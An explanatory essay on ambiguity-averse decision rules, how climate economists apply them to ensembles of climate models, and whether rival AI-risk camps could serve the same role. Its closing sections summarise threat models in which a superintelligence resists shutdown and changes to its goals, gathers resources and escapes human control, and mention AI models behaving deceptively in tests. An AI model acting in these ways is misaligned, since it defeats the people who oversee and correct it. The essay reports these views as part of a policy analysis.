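# Climate model ensembles and rival AI risk worldviews as sets of priors: where the comparison fails

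## How rival models become a set of priors for policy

Climate scientists forecast warming with collections of different computer models, called ensembles. The models in an ensemble share much of their physics, and all of them show warming when carbon dioxide rises. The amount of warming varies between models, so the same emissions lead to different probabilities in different models. Economists who work on climate policy have developed ways to choose a policy without settling which model is right. They treat each model's probabilities as a "prior", meaning a starting assignment of probabilities to outcomes, and judge every policy against the whole collection of priors, called the prior set.

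People who study artificial intelligence disagree about probabilities too. Some think AI has a substantial chance of causing a catastrophe for humanity this century, and others think the chance is tiny. A government could try to handle this disagreement the way climate economists handle theirs, using rival views of AI in place of rival climate models. Whether that would work depends on what the method requires of its models.

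### Risk and ambiguity

Economists call it risk when the outcome is unknown but the probabilities are known, as with a fair coin, and ambiguity when it is unclear which probabilities are right. In 1961 the American decision theorist Daniel Ellsberg used examples with urns to show why the difference might matter.

One urn holds 50 red balls and 50 black ones, and another holds 100 balls in an unknown mix of red and black. A player picks an urn, names a colour, draws a ball and wins $100 if the colour matches. Many people do not care which colour they name but prefer the urn with the known mix. No single probability can account for this. Someone who prefers the known urn when betting on red must think red has less than a 50% chance in the unknown urn. The same person prefers the known urn when betting on black, so black must also have less than a 50% chance, but the two chances have to add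 up to 100%. These players act as if they had several probabilities in mind and disliked depending on which was correct. This dislike is called ambiguity aversion, and in policy it means preferring options whose expected value varies less across the rival models.

A strict Bayesian would call the players irrational. In the standard theory, which the statistician Leonard Savage derived from a list of axioms in 1954, a rational person acts as if every event had exactly one probability, however thin the evidence. Ellsberg's players break the axiom called the "sure-thing principle", which holds that if two options pay the same in some outcome, the amount they pay there should not affect the choice between them. Another of Ellsberg's urns shows this. It holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown mix, and many people would rather bet on red than on black. If yellow is then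 added as a winner to both bets, the sure-thing principle requires the ranking to stay the same. Many people switch, however, because "black or yellow" has exactly 60 winning balls, while "red or yellow" could have anywhere from 30 to 90.

Heal and Millner (2015) note in *Should climate policy account for ambiguity?* that people often keep to these choices even after someone has explained the violation to them. This is evidence about psychology and does not settle what a government ought to do. Heal and Millner base their argument for abandoning Savage's theory on the quality of the information a climate policymaker has, rather than on these choices, because the urns have an artificial symmetry that real problems lack.

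Ambiguity means not knowing which model in a set to trust. A worse kind of ignorance is misspecification, which Berger and Marinacci (2017), in *Model Uncertainty in Climate Change Economics*, define as the case in which the true model may lie outside the set. Hansen and Sargent, in *Risk, Ambiguity, and Misspecification*, also treat flaws in the models themselves as a separate category. The rules below deal with ambiguity, so they offer no protection if every model in the set is wrong in the same direction.

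### Why not average the models?

A policymaker with twenty forecasts could weight them, average them into one distribution and apply the standard theory. Sometimes this is clearly right. Heal and Millner give the example of FiveThirtyEight, a website that combined many election polls into one forecast, weighting each poll by its record, and did better than any single poll. This works because elections are frequent, the polls are roughly independent, and the results show which pollsters to trust.

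Climate models provide much less basis for choosing weights. Millner, Dietz and Heal (2012), in *Scientific Ambiguity and Climate Policy*, point out that the published estimates of how strongly the planet responds to carbon dioxide rest on different model structures, statistical methods and observations. The estimates are not independent of one another. Scientists have already used the historical temperature record to produce them, so nobody can use it again to determine which fits best, and any weights would mostly be someone's judgement.

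Averaging the models' probabilities then hides the judgement used to weight them. Suppose one well-tested model gives a 12% chance of disaster, while in another case two untested models give 20% and 4% and an analyst weights them equally. Both cases go into the standard calculation as 12%. Millner and colleagues think a planner should be able to tell them apart. They call the probabilities inside each model "conditionally objective", since they follow from the data if that model is right, whereas the weights between models are subjective. A planner who would rather not rely heavily on subjective weights needs a rule that keeps them separate from the probabilities inside each model.

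A Bayesian can reasonably reply that somebody has to choose a policy, and that refusing to write down weights doesn't make the choice any better informed. Heal and Millner think it is defensible to use hard-to-justify probabilities for the sake of consistency, but they find this hard to accept for public decisions that are supposed to rest on science. Much of the disagreement is about whether to judge a decision rule only by the appeal of each of its axioms, or also by how sensible its advice looks when the evidence is poor.

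### Three rules and a worked example

Take a catastrophe that would cost 100 and an action that would make it less likely. Write p(a, θ) for the probability of catastrophe under model θ if the planner adopts policy a. Two models supply these policy-conditional probabilities:

| | No action | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 20% | 5% |
| Model 2 | 4% | 2% |

The action cuts the expected loss by 15 under model 1 and by 2 under model 2. It is worth taking under both models if its price is below 2, and under neither if its price is above 15. In between, the answer depends on which model is right, and decision rules differ. The economist Truman Bewley proposed in 1986 that a decision maker should rank one option above another only when it is better under every prior in the set. This is honest about the disagreement between models, but it gives a planner no ranking at any price between 2 and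 15. Heal and Millner observe that under this approach, one model out of a thousand is enough to block a ranking if it reverses the order given by the rest.

A planner who gives the models equal weight and maximises expected value calculates an average loss of 12 without action and 3.5 with it, so would pay up to 8.5 for the action.

A planner following the maxmin rule evaluates each option under the prior that gives it the lowest expected utility, then chooses the option with the highest of these values. Model 1 is the worst case with or without action. Its expected loss is 20 without action and 5 plus the price of action with it, so the planner will pay up to 15. This limit would be the same if model 2's probabilities were a hundred times smaller, because model 2 is not the worst case for either option.

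Gilboa and Schmeidler gave this rule its foundation in 1989. They replaced Savage's axioms with others, of which two do most of the work. One, "certainty-independence", requires that blending two options with the same sure payoff never changes their ranking. The other, "uncertainty aversion", is a taste for hedging: someone indifferent between two gambles never ranks a blend of them below either one. Together with some standard conditions, these imply that the person acts as if there were a set C of probability distributions, and prefers option f to option g when

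min over p in C of E_p[u(f)] > min over p in C of E_p[u(g)],

where u is the person's utility and E_p is the average under the distribution p. The rule also reproduces the choices in Ellsberg's three-colour urn. If the share of black balls could be anything from zero to two thirds, the worst case for a bet on black is zero and red is better, while "black or yellow" is certain to have a two-thirds chance and beats "red or yellow", whose worst case is one third.

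Gilboa and Schmeidler derive the set C from a person's preferences. An analyst who instead fills C with published models makes a further decision that their theorem doesn't cover, and under maxmin that decision can determine the policy. If the example included a model 3, under which the probability is 50% without action and 10% with it, the maxmin planner's limit would rise from 15 to 40, however few people believed model 3. Hansen and Sargent warn that considering only bad outcomes can lead to extreme policies that do poorly in more normal conditions.

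Savage himself suggested another criterion, minimax regret, for cases with little information. An option's regret under a model is how far it falls short of the best available choice under that model. The criterion picks the option whose largest regret across the models is smallest. In the two-model example, its limit also happens to be 8.5.

The smooth ambiguity rule allows degrees of caution between averaging and maxmin. It comes from Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*. The planner picks the policy a with the highest value of

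V(a) = Σ p_m φ(EU_m(a)).

Here EU_m(a) is the expected utility of the policy if model m is right, and the second-order weight p_m is the probability the planner gives to model m being right. The function φ is increasing, and if it is a straight line, the formula reduces to ordinary averaging. If φ is concave, bending downwards like the utility function of someone who dislikes risk, a bad result under one model counts for more than an equally large good result under another. Klibanoff and colleagues wanted to separate a person's beliefs, which the models and weights represent, from the person's attitude to ambiguity, which the curve of φ represents.

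For any concave φ and equal weights, the most the planner would pay for the action in the example is between 8.5 and 15. At a price of 8.5, the average loss is 12 whether or not the planner acts, but the losses under the two models are 13.5 and 10.5 with the action and 20 and 4 without it. A planner averse to ambiguity prefers the narrower spread, and so would pay at least 8.5. At any price above 15, the action is worse under both models, so a planner with any increasing φ would reject it.

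For example, suppose utility is minus the loss and φ(x) = −e^(−αx), where a larger α means stronger aversion. At α = 0.1, the planner treats the "20% or 4%" of doing nothing as equivalent to a known 14.9% chance of catastrophe, and the "5% or 2%" that remains after action as equivalent to a known 3.6%. The planner will therefore accept a loss of up to 11.3, the difference between the two, in order to act. This limit is 9.1 at α = 0.02 and 14.6 at α = 0.5, which is nearly the maxmin answer.

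At the margin, an ambiguity-averse planner, whose φ is concave, behaves like an averager who has replaced each weight p_m with one proportional to p_m φ′(EU_m(a)), where φ′ is the slope of φ. The slope is steeper where expected utility is lower, so pessimistic models get more weight. At α = 0.1, model 1's effective weight rises from 50% to 83% with no action, but only to 57% with free action. The weights depend on the policy because acting brings the models' expected utilities closer together. This narrowing is also why ambiguity aversion raises the price here, though it need not do so for every policy.

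The smooth rule still requires second-order weights, which seemed too arbitrary to use for averaging. In *Ambiguity and Climate Policy*, an earlier version of their work, Millner, Dietz and Heal (2010) admit that this leaves them "a little uneasy", because a planner who cannot settle on weights for the models might also need weights on those weights, and so on without end. The rule still relies on subjective judgement, but it gives a lower rating to policies whose value depends heavily on that judgement.

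### Twenty densities in one economic model

Millner, Dietz and Heal applied the smooth rule to climate sensitivity, the long-run warming caused by a doubling of atmospheric carbon dioxide. Their prior set was 20 probability densities from published studies, each a curve that shows how probability is spread over the possible values of climate sensitivity. They saw no objective way to tell the better studies from the worse, so they gave each a second-order weight of one twentieth.

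The three economists used DICE, William Nordhaus's economic model, to translate degrees of warming into human welfare. In DICE, production causes emissions, emissions warm the planet, and warming reduces output through an equation called the damage function. The economists took two emissions paths as fixed. One was business as usual, and the other aimed to hold carbon dioxide at 560 parts per million, double the pre-industrial level. They ran DICE along each path for a range of climate sensitivities, and each run produced a stream of future consumption. For each path, they averaged the utility of these streams over each of the 20 densities, then used the smooth rule to combine the 20 expected utilities into a single value. They converted each path's value into the constant level of consumption per person that would give the same value, and expressed the difference between the two paths as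 a percentage of consumption.

Millner and colleagues used fixed paths because of computing limits. Ideally, the planner would search for the best path while learning about climate sensitivity, but that would mean updating 59 quantities as evidence comes in (two for each of 20 densities, plus 19 independent weights), which is too many for conventional methods. Millner and colleagues instead computed two extremes, one in which the planner learns which density is right after a single 30-year step and one in which the planner never learns anything. They expected any realistic case to lie between the two. Because the paths are fixed, their results estimate how much a given cut in emissions is worth but do not identify the best cut.

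The answer turned almost entirely on the damage function. With the standard one in DICE, 2.5°C of warming costs 1.7% of GDP and 5°C costs 6.5%. A planner with no ambiguity aversion then gains 0.63% from the 560 ppm path. Millner and colleagues measured ambiguity aversion with a coefficient, ξ, and took 10 as their representative value, at the top of a range that other economists had calibrated to laboratory experiments. Even at ξ = 50, the gain rose only to 0.76%. (These figures are for the case without learning.)

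The economist Martin Weitzman had argued that damages of 6.5% were remarkably low for 5°C of warming, a larger change than the one between the depth of the last ice age and today. His damage function also gives 1.7% at 2.5°C, but it rises to 9% at 4°C and 25% at 5°C. With these steeper damages, Millner and colleagues found that the 560 ppm path was worth about 20% of consumption to a planner with no ambiguity aversion and about 45% at ξ = 10. They call the extra value that comes from ambiguity aversion the ambiguity premium. It was about 25 percentage points with the steep damages, compared with about an eighth of a point with the flat damages at an extreme setting of ξ.

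The steepness of damages matters because the densities' disagreement affects welfare mainly in the upper tails, where they differ on how likely a very high climate sensitivity is. At low sensitivities there is little warming on either path, so disagreement there hardly changes anyone's consumption. If damages stay modest at high temperatures, fat and thin tails lead to similar futures, but if damages rise steeply, only the fat tail brings a real chance of ruin, and the 20 expected utilities spread apart.

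A formula for the discount rate, the rate at which a planner marks down future benefits, shows the competing forces. Suppose consumption grows at an uncertain rate, and the models disagree about its average. Then, under some simplifying assumptions, the discount rate is

ρ = δ + ημ − (η²/2)(σ² + σ₀²) − ξ|1 − η²|σ₀²/2.

The first term, δ, is plain impatience. The second gives future gains less weight if people will be richer by then, where μ is expected growth and η sets how much less. The third is a correction for risk. The last is a correction for ambiguity and depends on σ₀², the variance between the models' average growth rates. With DICE's own damages, that variance was less than a millionth of the growth rate, and the last term was negligible compared with the second. Weitzman's damages made the spread in growth rates ten to a hundred times larger relative to growth in the twenty-second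 century. The set-up also makes the ambiguity term zero at η = 1, so ambiguity aversion makes no difference in that case.

Replacing one damage function with the other, with no ambiguity aversion, raised the gain from under 1% to about 20%. That effect is far bigger than the effect of ambiguity aversion under the standard damages, yet the prior set did not include the damage function. Millner and colleagues left it out deliberately, because climate science supplied probability densities for climate sensitivity and nobody had credible ones for damages. They note the irony that the least ambiguous part of the problem was the only part they could model. Berger and Marinacci show how much damage estimates can differ, using three curves that other researchers had fitted to the same 20 estimates of economic losses. At 3°C the average loss is between 1.7% and 2.4% of world GDP across the three curves,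 but at 5°C it is 7%, 14% or 31%, depending on the curve.

### Camps in place of models

The AI counterpart would replace the climate economists' densities with camps, groups of people whose views on AI risk share assumptions about how AI and society work. In one study by the Forecasting Research Institute, a group worried about AI gave a median estimate of 20% for an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or something comparably bad and permanent, and a sceptical group gave 0.12%. If each camp is a θ, the two estimates look like a column of the table above. An equal-weight average is about 10%, which is far from both medians. A maxmin planner would use only the worried camp's estimates, provided that camp was the more pessimistic one under every available policy. The smooth rule would fall between these two approaches, but someone would first have to decide how much weight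 each camp deserves.

The arithmetic runs as easily on camps as on models. Millner, Dietz and Heal, though, could rely on several features of the climate case that two numbers from two camps do not automatically bring with them:

- The rivals describe the same thing. All 20 densities are about climate sensitivity, and all of them feed into one economic model, so the expected utilities that come out are comparable.
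- Policy has a known point of entry. The emissions path changes what a given climate sensitivity does to people, and it leaves the density for climate sensitivity alone. Running the model again with another path gives every rival's verdict on that path.
- Lower emissions bring the rivals closer together. With less carbon dioxide in the air it matters less which density is right, and the ambiguity premium comes from this.
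- Evidence could in principle pick a winner. Denti and Pomatto (2022), in *Model and Predictive Uncertainty*, give the smooth rule a later foundation and study a special case in which the decision maker believes that data can reveal the true probabilities. Climate sensitivity is a physical quantity, so that belief is at least reasonable, even if the data arrive slowly.
- The densities come from somewhere other than the planner's opinion. Each is the result of fitting a stated model to observations, and the case for keeping the densities apart from the second-order weights rests on that difference in origin.

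## What climate models share and where they disagree

Climate models share the same basic physical laws, but modellers build a great deal on top of them in different ways. The models therefore differ in more than the values of a few parameters, contrary to a common summary. If parameter values were the only difference, the models' disagreements would be much tidier than those between people with opposing views of AI. Economists have even applied the rules for ambiguity to a rival model in which human emissions do not warm the planet.

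### Common laws, approximate clouds

The most detailed climate models, called general circulation models, divide the atmosphere and ocean into a three-dimensional grid. At each time step, a computer solves equations for the movement of air and water, the conservation of energy, and the passage of sunlight and heat through the atmosphere. Millner and colleagues describe the laws of thermodynamics and fluid dynamics, and the fact that carbon dioxide traps outgoing heat, as "unimpeachable". They say that the models scientists use to turn these principles into predictions, however, do not always agree.

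Much of the disagreement comes from the size of the grid cells. They are typically around 100 kilometres wide, which is too large to simulate individual clouds. Modellers instead write formulas, called parametrisations, that estimate the average effect of the clouds in a cell from its temperature, humidity and winds. Physics constrains these formulas but doesn't fully determine them, so different teams write different ones.

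Clouds cool the planet by reflecting sunlight and warm it by trapping heat. If warming thins the low clouds over the oceans, more sunlight gets through and the planet warms further. Kuma, Bender and Jönsson (2022), in *Climate model code genealogy and its relation to climate feedbacks and sensitivity*, note that differences in this cloud feedback explain most of the spread in climate sensitivity between current models. In the average model of the early 2010s, changes in the sunlight that clouds reflect slightly damped warming, by about 0.02 watts per square metre for each degree, but in the average model of the next generation they amplified it by 0.12 watts.

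### Parameters, structures and statistical estimates

The best-known ensemble comes from the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP), in which modelling centres around the world run the same experiments so that researchers can compare the results. Its sixth phase, CMIP6, supplied most of the projections for the latest assessment by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research. *Future Global Climate* (Lee, Marotzke and colleagues), the assessment's chapter on projections, describes several kinds of ensemble that reveal different sources of uncertainty.

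Some of the spread comes from chance differences in how the weather develops, not from rival views. A team can run one model many times with only very slight changes to the starting conditions, and the weather will develop differently each time. In 50 such runs of a Canadian model, 90% of the values for a given year's global temperature fell within a band just under 0.4°C wide.

In a perturbed-physics ensemble, a team keeps one model's equations and varies its uncertain parameters, such as how readily cloud droplets turn into rain, within ranges that fit the observations. The resulting versions disagree only about parameter values. The Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP) compares models built by different teams. These models may use different formulas for clouds and include different processes. For example, some calculate how much carbon dioxide the land and ocean absorb, while others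 need the concentration in the air as an input. Adjusting one model's parameters therefore won't generally turn it into another.

The 20 probability densities that Millner, Dietz and Heal used as their set of priors come from competing statistical studies of one number, climate sensitivity. A climate model with fixed settings has a single climate sensitivity, so researchers have to combine models with observations and statistical assumptions to get a density. Two teams could therefore start from similar models and arrive at different densities. Because the densities all describe one number, they leave out most of the structural variety in climate science. An economist who wanted to use the CMIP6 models themselves as priors would first have to decide how to turn each model's forecast into probabilities.

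### Why an ensemble is not a random sample

CMIP contains whatever models the modelling centres choose to submit, and researchers call it an "ensemble of opportunity". The models are not a random sample of all the plausible ways of representing the climate, so the share of them with a given result is not necessarily a fair estimate of that result's probability.

Many climate models are related because modellers often start from someone else's code, change parts of it and give the result a new name. Kuma, Bender and Jönsson used publications and online records to trace the ancestry of 167 models, including 114 from the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP). They focused on the code for the atmosphere because most of the uncertainty about climate sensitivity arises there. The published version of their study sorts the models into 12 main families, according to *Family trees clarify relationships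 among climate models* (Stanley, 2023).

According to the 2022 draft, three model families supplied about 70% of the runs in CMIP6, up from about half in each of the two previous phases. They descend from models at the US National Center for Atmospheric Research, the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts and the UK Met Office. The first two families split from a common ancestor in the 1980s. A family's size is a poor guide to its quality, because it also depends on who can use the code. The American code is public and many European centres have a licence for the European Centre's code, while some other centres largely keep theirs private.

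Researchers can also look for dependence between models in their results. Kuma and colleagues cite a 2011 calculation by Pennell and Reichler, who compared the errors of 24 models from an earlier phase of CMIP and concluded that the set was equivalent to about eight independent models.

Teams that share no code can still make the same mistakes, because they check their models against the same datasets and adjust, or "tune", them to match the same historical record. A model that overstates both the warming from carbon dioxide and the cooling from air pollution, for instance, may reproduce past warming because the two errors cancel out, then predict too much warming once the pollution clears. A process that every team has left out is even harder to detect, because the omission doesn't make the models disagree.

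Similar results do not prove copying, however, because independent teams might converge as they all get closer to the truth. When a centre does borrow code, it may do so because the code is good. Kuma and colleagues warn that giving related models less weight can mean discounting a sound approach because others recognised it as sound.

Correcting for shared ancestry can narrow or widen the differences between generations of climate models. With every run counted equally, average climate sensitivity is 0.47°C higher in CMIP6 than in the previous phase, CMIP5. When Kuma and colleagues weighted the models by their code ancestry, the gap shrank to 0.06°C, which suggests that much of the apparent increase came from large families of sensitive models. But the same weights increased the difference between the phases in how strongly a doubling of carbon dioxide disturbs the planet's energy balance,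 from 0.11 to 0.19 watts per square metre.

Lee and colleagues report a test on CMIP5 that treated any two models with the same atmosphere or ocean component as one model. This changed the projected warming over the century by much less than 0.1°C, but it substantially changed how much the models agreed about El Niño, the periodic warming of the tropical Pacific. No single correction suits every question, and common practice is still fairly rough. *Estimating Climate Sensitivity Using Bayesian Model Averaging for CMIP Models* (2026), for example, groups 51 simulations under 37 model names so that models with many runs do not dominate, but models with different names can still share code.

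Copied models affect some decision rules more than others. Averaging and the smooth ambiguity rule both count a copied model twice if they give every model equal weight. Under maxmin, ten copies of a model have the same effect as one, but a single extreme model that does not belong in the set can distort the decision.

### The models that warmed too much

According to Carbon Brief's *How climate scientists should handle ‘hot models’* (2022), a guest article by climate researchers, 18% of CMIP6 models had a climate sensitivity above 5°C, and more than a quarter were more sensitive than any model in CMIP5. Several studies found that the most sensitive models reproduced historical temperatures poorly, and those tested on the last ice age also had trouble simulating it.

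Earlier IPCC assessments mostly followed what critics call "model democracy", in which every model counts equally. The latest assessment dropped this approach for global temperature. Its team averaged the results of three studies that had used observed warming to constrain the models' projections. They then combined this average with projections from a much simpler model, which they had set to match a separate, narrower estimate of climate sensitivity. The projected warming by 2100 was 0.2°C to 0.7°C lower than the plain average of the CMIP6 models, depending on the emissions scenario.

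For most other quantities, such as regional rainfall, the IPCC had no comparable evidence to narrow the range. Lee and colleagues say that no universal, robust method exists for weighting the models in an ensemble. By default, they give the range covering the middle 90% of the models only about a two-thirds chance of containing the true value, to allow for uncertainty that the models do not represent. The IPCC's experts therefore thought that the raw ensemble ran too hot for global temperature and that an ensemble's spread usually understates the uncertainty.

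A Carbon Brief article recommends leaving the hot models out of studies of likely outcomes and keeping them for studies of unlikely but severe ones. That is sensible advice for a scientist, but a maxmin planner still has to decide whether the hot models belong in the set.

### Disputes over what belongs in the model

Some climate disputes are about which processes a model should include. Much of the West Antarctic ice sheet rests on ground below sea level, and floating shelves of ice hold back the glaciers behind them. Glaciologists disagree about whether tall ice cliffs would keep collapsing under their own weight if those shelves broke up. A model that includes this process can produce much faster sea-level rise than one that doesn't.

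Lee and colleagues list feedbacks between land ice and climate among the processes that the experiments in CMIP6, the main climate model ensemble, cover only partly or not at all. To project sea level, the IPCC calculated the contribution from melting land ice separately and added it to the expansion of warming seawater from the CMIP6 models. The experiments also do not account for nuclear war, further pandemics or a fundamental technological change such as fusion power.

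Economists also have a structural dispute, over whether warming reduces the level of output or its growth. In DICE, the economic model that Millner and colleagues used, temperature does not affect productivity growth, and warming reduces each year's output by a fraction. Growth slows only indirectly, because there is less to invest. Other economists think that heat can slow productivity growth itself, so that the losses compound. If warming reduces the level of output by 0.5%, output after 80 years is 0.5% lower than it would have been. If warming instead reduces the economy's growth factor by 0.5% every year, output is about 33% lower by then.

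A modeller can sometimes turn a structural dispute into one about the value of a parameter. For example, an equation could split climate damage between the level of output and its growth, with a parameter for the share that falls on growth. One side would set this share to zero and the other to a positive number, and evidence could support either value or one in between. This works because both sides mean the same thing by temperature and output and disagree only about how they are related. Putting both views in one equation would be much harder if they disagreed about what to measure.

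The premise that rival climate models differ only in their parameters is therefore false, at least for climate science as a whole. The models do share a set of quantities, such as emissions, temperature and output, that lets an economist work out what a policy would do under each model. That may be enough for the decision rules, even when the models differ on something as basic as whether emissions cause warming.

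### A rival that rejects the problem

Millner and colleagues give a simple example with two models. In model 1, the climate does not respond to human emissions. In model 2 it does, and the future holds either high damage, d_H, or low damage, d_L. Reducing emissions by an amount a costs Λ(a) and raises the probability of low damage, π(a). If u₀ is the value of today's climate, the expected utilities are

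EU₁(a) = u₀ − Λ(a)

EU₂(a) = u₀ − Λ(a) − [d_H − π(a)(d_H − d_L)].

The term in square brackets is the expected damage in model 2. Reducing emissions costs the same in both models, so this damage is the whole difference between them, and it shrinks as *a* rises. Millner and colleagues prove that if each further cut in emissions costs more and achieves less than the one before, greater ambiguity aversion always raises the best level of *a*. This holds even though the best choice under model 1 is to do nothing. Model 1 also contradicts one of the principles they call unimpeachable, so the proof does not require the models to agree about the physics.

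Van der Ploeg and Rezai (2017), in *The Agnostic’s Response to Climate Deniers*, quantify a similar dispute. Their "science" model is a standard version of DICE. Their "denier" model is the same except that new industrial emissions never enter the atmosphere. In the denier model, past emissions still warm the planet by 1.3°C, whatever the policy. In the science model, warming peaks at about 3.4°C with the best carbon price and at 7°C with none.

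They compared the two policies by their effect on welfare. The table gives welfare as a percentage of one year's world GDP, measured from the science model's outcome with no carbon price.

| | Carbon price | No carbon price |
|---|---|---|
| Science model | 17% | 0% |
| Denier model | 34% | 41% |

A carbon price gains 17% if the science model is right and wastes 7% if the denier model is right. A planner who maximises expected welfare should choose it unless the denier model has more than about a 70% chance of being right. The price is also the better choice under maxmin, because the worst case is 17% with it and 0% without it, and under minimax regret, because the largest possible regret is 7% with it and 17% without it.

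The planner can also set a price in between. The best price in 2020 is $21.1 per tonne of carbon dioxide if there is no chance that the deniers are right, and $19.1 if there is a 10% chance. Van der Ploeg and Rezai take this as evidence that a little doubt leaves policy essentially unchanged. The small effect is not very surprising, because the price falls almost in a straight line, by about $2 for every ten percentage points of doubt. At 50% doubt, the price is $10.8, about half the original. Peak warming is less responsive, and at 50% doubt it is still less than 1°C higher than with no doubt.

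Ambiguity aversion pushes the carbon price back up. A planner with an ambiguity-aversion coefficient of 800 who gives the deniers a 50% chance of being right behaves like an ambiguity-neutral planner who gives them 20%, and sets a price of $17.1. That coefficient is extremely high, and van der Ploeg and Rezai find only a small effect at low values.

Ordinary disagreements among economists can matter far more than a modest chance that the deniers are right. When van der Ploeg and Rezai let the government discount the future at a lower rate than private households do, the carbon price rose from $21 to $91 if the deniers were given no chance of being right. Giving them a 10% chance lowered it only to $84. When damages were assumed to rise more steeply at high temperatures, the cost of having no carbon price if the science model is right rose from 17% to 189% of a year's GDP, while the cost of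 an unnecessary carbon price if the denier model is right rose only from 7% to 12%.

They also combined the disputes, pairing high or low economic growth with high or low damages under both the science and the denier models. They then compared five policies across the eight resulting worlds. The carbon price designed for low growth and high damages had the smallest maximum regret, at 11% of GDP, compared with 189% for having no price. Without the denier worlds, the best policy by this criterion was still a carbon price, but it was the standard DICE price, with a maximum regret of 2%.

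The method could handle such a radical rival model partly because van der Ploeg and Rezai built it themselves. They changed one equation in DICE and kept its economy, damage function and discount rate, so every carbon price has a definite value in both models, in the same units. The two models differ in a single parameter, the share of new industrial emissions that reaches the atmosphere, which is one in the science model and zero in the denier model.

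Real opponents of climate policy don't necessarily hold the view in the denier model. Van der Ploeg and Rezai quote Scott Pruitt, then head of the US Environmental Protection Agency, who said in 2017 that he would not agree that human activity was a primary contributor to warming. Someone could take that position and still think emissions have some effect. Van der Ploeg and Rezai also acknowledge that deniers might be less patient than climate scientists, or less willing to sacrifice for future generations, but they assume at first that both groups weigh the future the same way.

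In the denier model, cutting emissions wastes money, but the loss is limited and nothing terrible follows. The science model has the worse outcome with or without a carbon price, so a cautious planner always knows which model to worry about.

The conclusion would change if the policy were dangerous under the rival model. Suppose an unnecessary carbon price cost 60% of a year's GDP instead of 7%. The denier row of the table would then read −19% with the carbon price and 41% without it. A planner using maxmin would reject the carbon price, because the worst case would be −19% with it and 0% without it. A planner using minimax regret would also reject it, because the largest possible regret would be 60% with it and 17% without it. A planner maximising expected welfare would accept it only if the chance that the rival model was right were below 22%.

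## What AI risk camps disagree about

Van der Ploeg and Rezai could represent climate deniers by adjusting the DICE model, but people who disagree about AI have no agreed model to adjust. Some of their disagreements are parametric. For instance, two people might both think that an AI system could escape human control, but put the chance at 5% and 50%. Other disagreements are structural, meaning that the two sides include different causes, variables or outcomes. Someone who worries that a few companies will use obedient AI to seize permanent power has in mind a danger that doesn't involve escape, so their view can't be represented as a lower estimate of the chance of escape.

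### Four causal stories

The table simplifies four views of where the danger lies. Many people hold parts of more than one.

| Camp | What drives the outcome | Outcome feared | Policy favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escape from control | How far AI surpasses people, and whether training gives it the intended goals | Human extinction | A worldwide ban on superintelligence |
| Normal technology | How fast organisations adopt AI, who controls it, and how institutions respond | Accidents, misuse, inequality and concentrated power | Resilience and wide access to AI |
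| Gradual loss of influence | How far economies and governments still depend on people | Permanent disempowerment without any AI revolt | Limits on dependence on AI and on concentrated power |
| Rivals or delay | Who leads, by how much, and how soon the benefits arrive | Domination by a hostile power, or lost cures and growth | Faster development with fewer restrictions |

Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Nate Soares, its president, gave the escape story its best-known form in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), their argument starts from the fact that developers grow AI systems rather than design them. Training adjusts billions of numbers inside a system until it gives good answers. This shapes the system's behaviour, but nobody can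 tell from the numbers what its goals are. Yudkowsky and Soares compare training to evolution. People evolved to like sweet food because it provided energy, but once they had enough control over their surroundings, they invented sweeteners that provide none.

In *The Problem*, MIRI's researchers expect AI progress to continue past the human level to superintelligence, meaning AI that substantially surpasses people in every capacity, including science and war. They argue that a superintelligence would pursue goals, because long and difficult tasks require persistent pursuit of a goal, and that present training methods would probably give it the wrong ones. A system can achieve almost any goal more easily if it stays switched on, resists changes to its goals and gathers resources. Those behaviors would bring a superintelligence into conflict with people, and the researchers expect people to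 lose. MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of extinction at "upward of 90%" unless governments respond aggressively and soon.

MIRI wants a worldwide ban on developing superintelligence. As a first step, it wants an "off switch", meaning the systems needed to track AI hardware and shut down advanced projects. Its governance team published a sample international agreement in November 2025 and condensed it in MIRI's *Summary* (2026). On the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares also call for limits on how many advanced chips a person can own and a ban on some research. They reject waiting for clearer evidence because nobody knows where the critical thresholds are.

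The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor point out in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that after someone invents a new AI method, companies still have to build products with it, people have to start using them, and organisations have to change how they work. Each of these stages limits how fast AI can spread. Electric power took nearly 40 years to show up in productivity figures after Edison opened his first central generating station, because factory owners had to redesign their factories around it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take decades to transform the economy too, and to spread most slowly where mistakes are dangerous. One hospital tool for detecting sepsis did well in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in practice.

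On this view, an AI system has to work reliably in minor tasks before anyone trusts it with important ones, so a system that took its instructions dangerously literally would fail early. Narayanan and Kapoor worry about accidents and misuse, but give more weight to the harm that people and companies could do with AI that works, such as mass surveillance and greater inequality. They want governments to build resilience, the ability to cope with developments nobody expected, and they reject policies that would confine powerful AI to a few organisations. Narayanan summarises this advice as "Improve resilience, promote diffusion" in slides that share the essay's title.

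Narayanan and Kapoor explain their disagreement with the escape camp in terms of two steps. Greater capability might give AI systems more power, and more power might lead to a loss of human control. They accept that capability will probably keep growing indefinitely, but think people can prevent the first step by limiting what AI systems have the power to do. They say their opponents have given up on preventing the first step and hope to prevent the second by making powerful AI share human aims. MIRI expects neither approach to work in time, so it wants to stop capability from growing.

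Both camps accept that some AI models have behaved deceptively in tests, but they draw opposite conclusions from this. Narayanan and Kapoor treat deception as an important engineering problem and expect that better AI will also help detect it. MIRI's researchers treat it as an early, clumsy form of a skill that will eventually defeat all detection.

In the third story, people lose influence without any AI system escaping. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) lists this among systemic risks. As AI takes over work, people lose the bargaining power that came from being needed. They may also come to rely on AI for thinking they used to do themselves. Meanwhile, AI-generated content makes it harder to know what is true, and a few organisations gain control of the most capable systems. Grey and Segerie stress that none of this requires any single AI system to behave badly. Making each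 system obey its owner would therefore not be enough, and might make things worse if the owners were the problem. The policies that follow from this story would preserve the influence of people whose labour is no longer needed.

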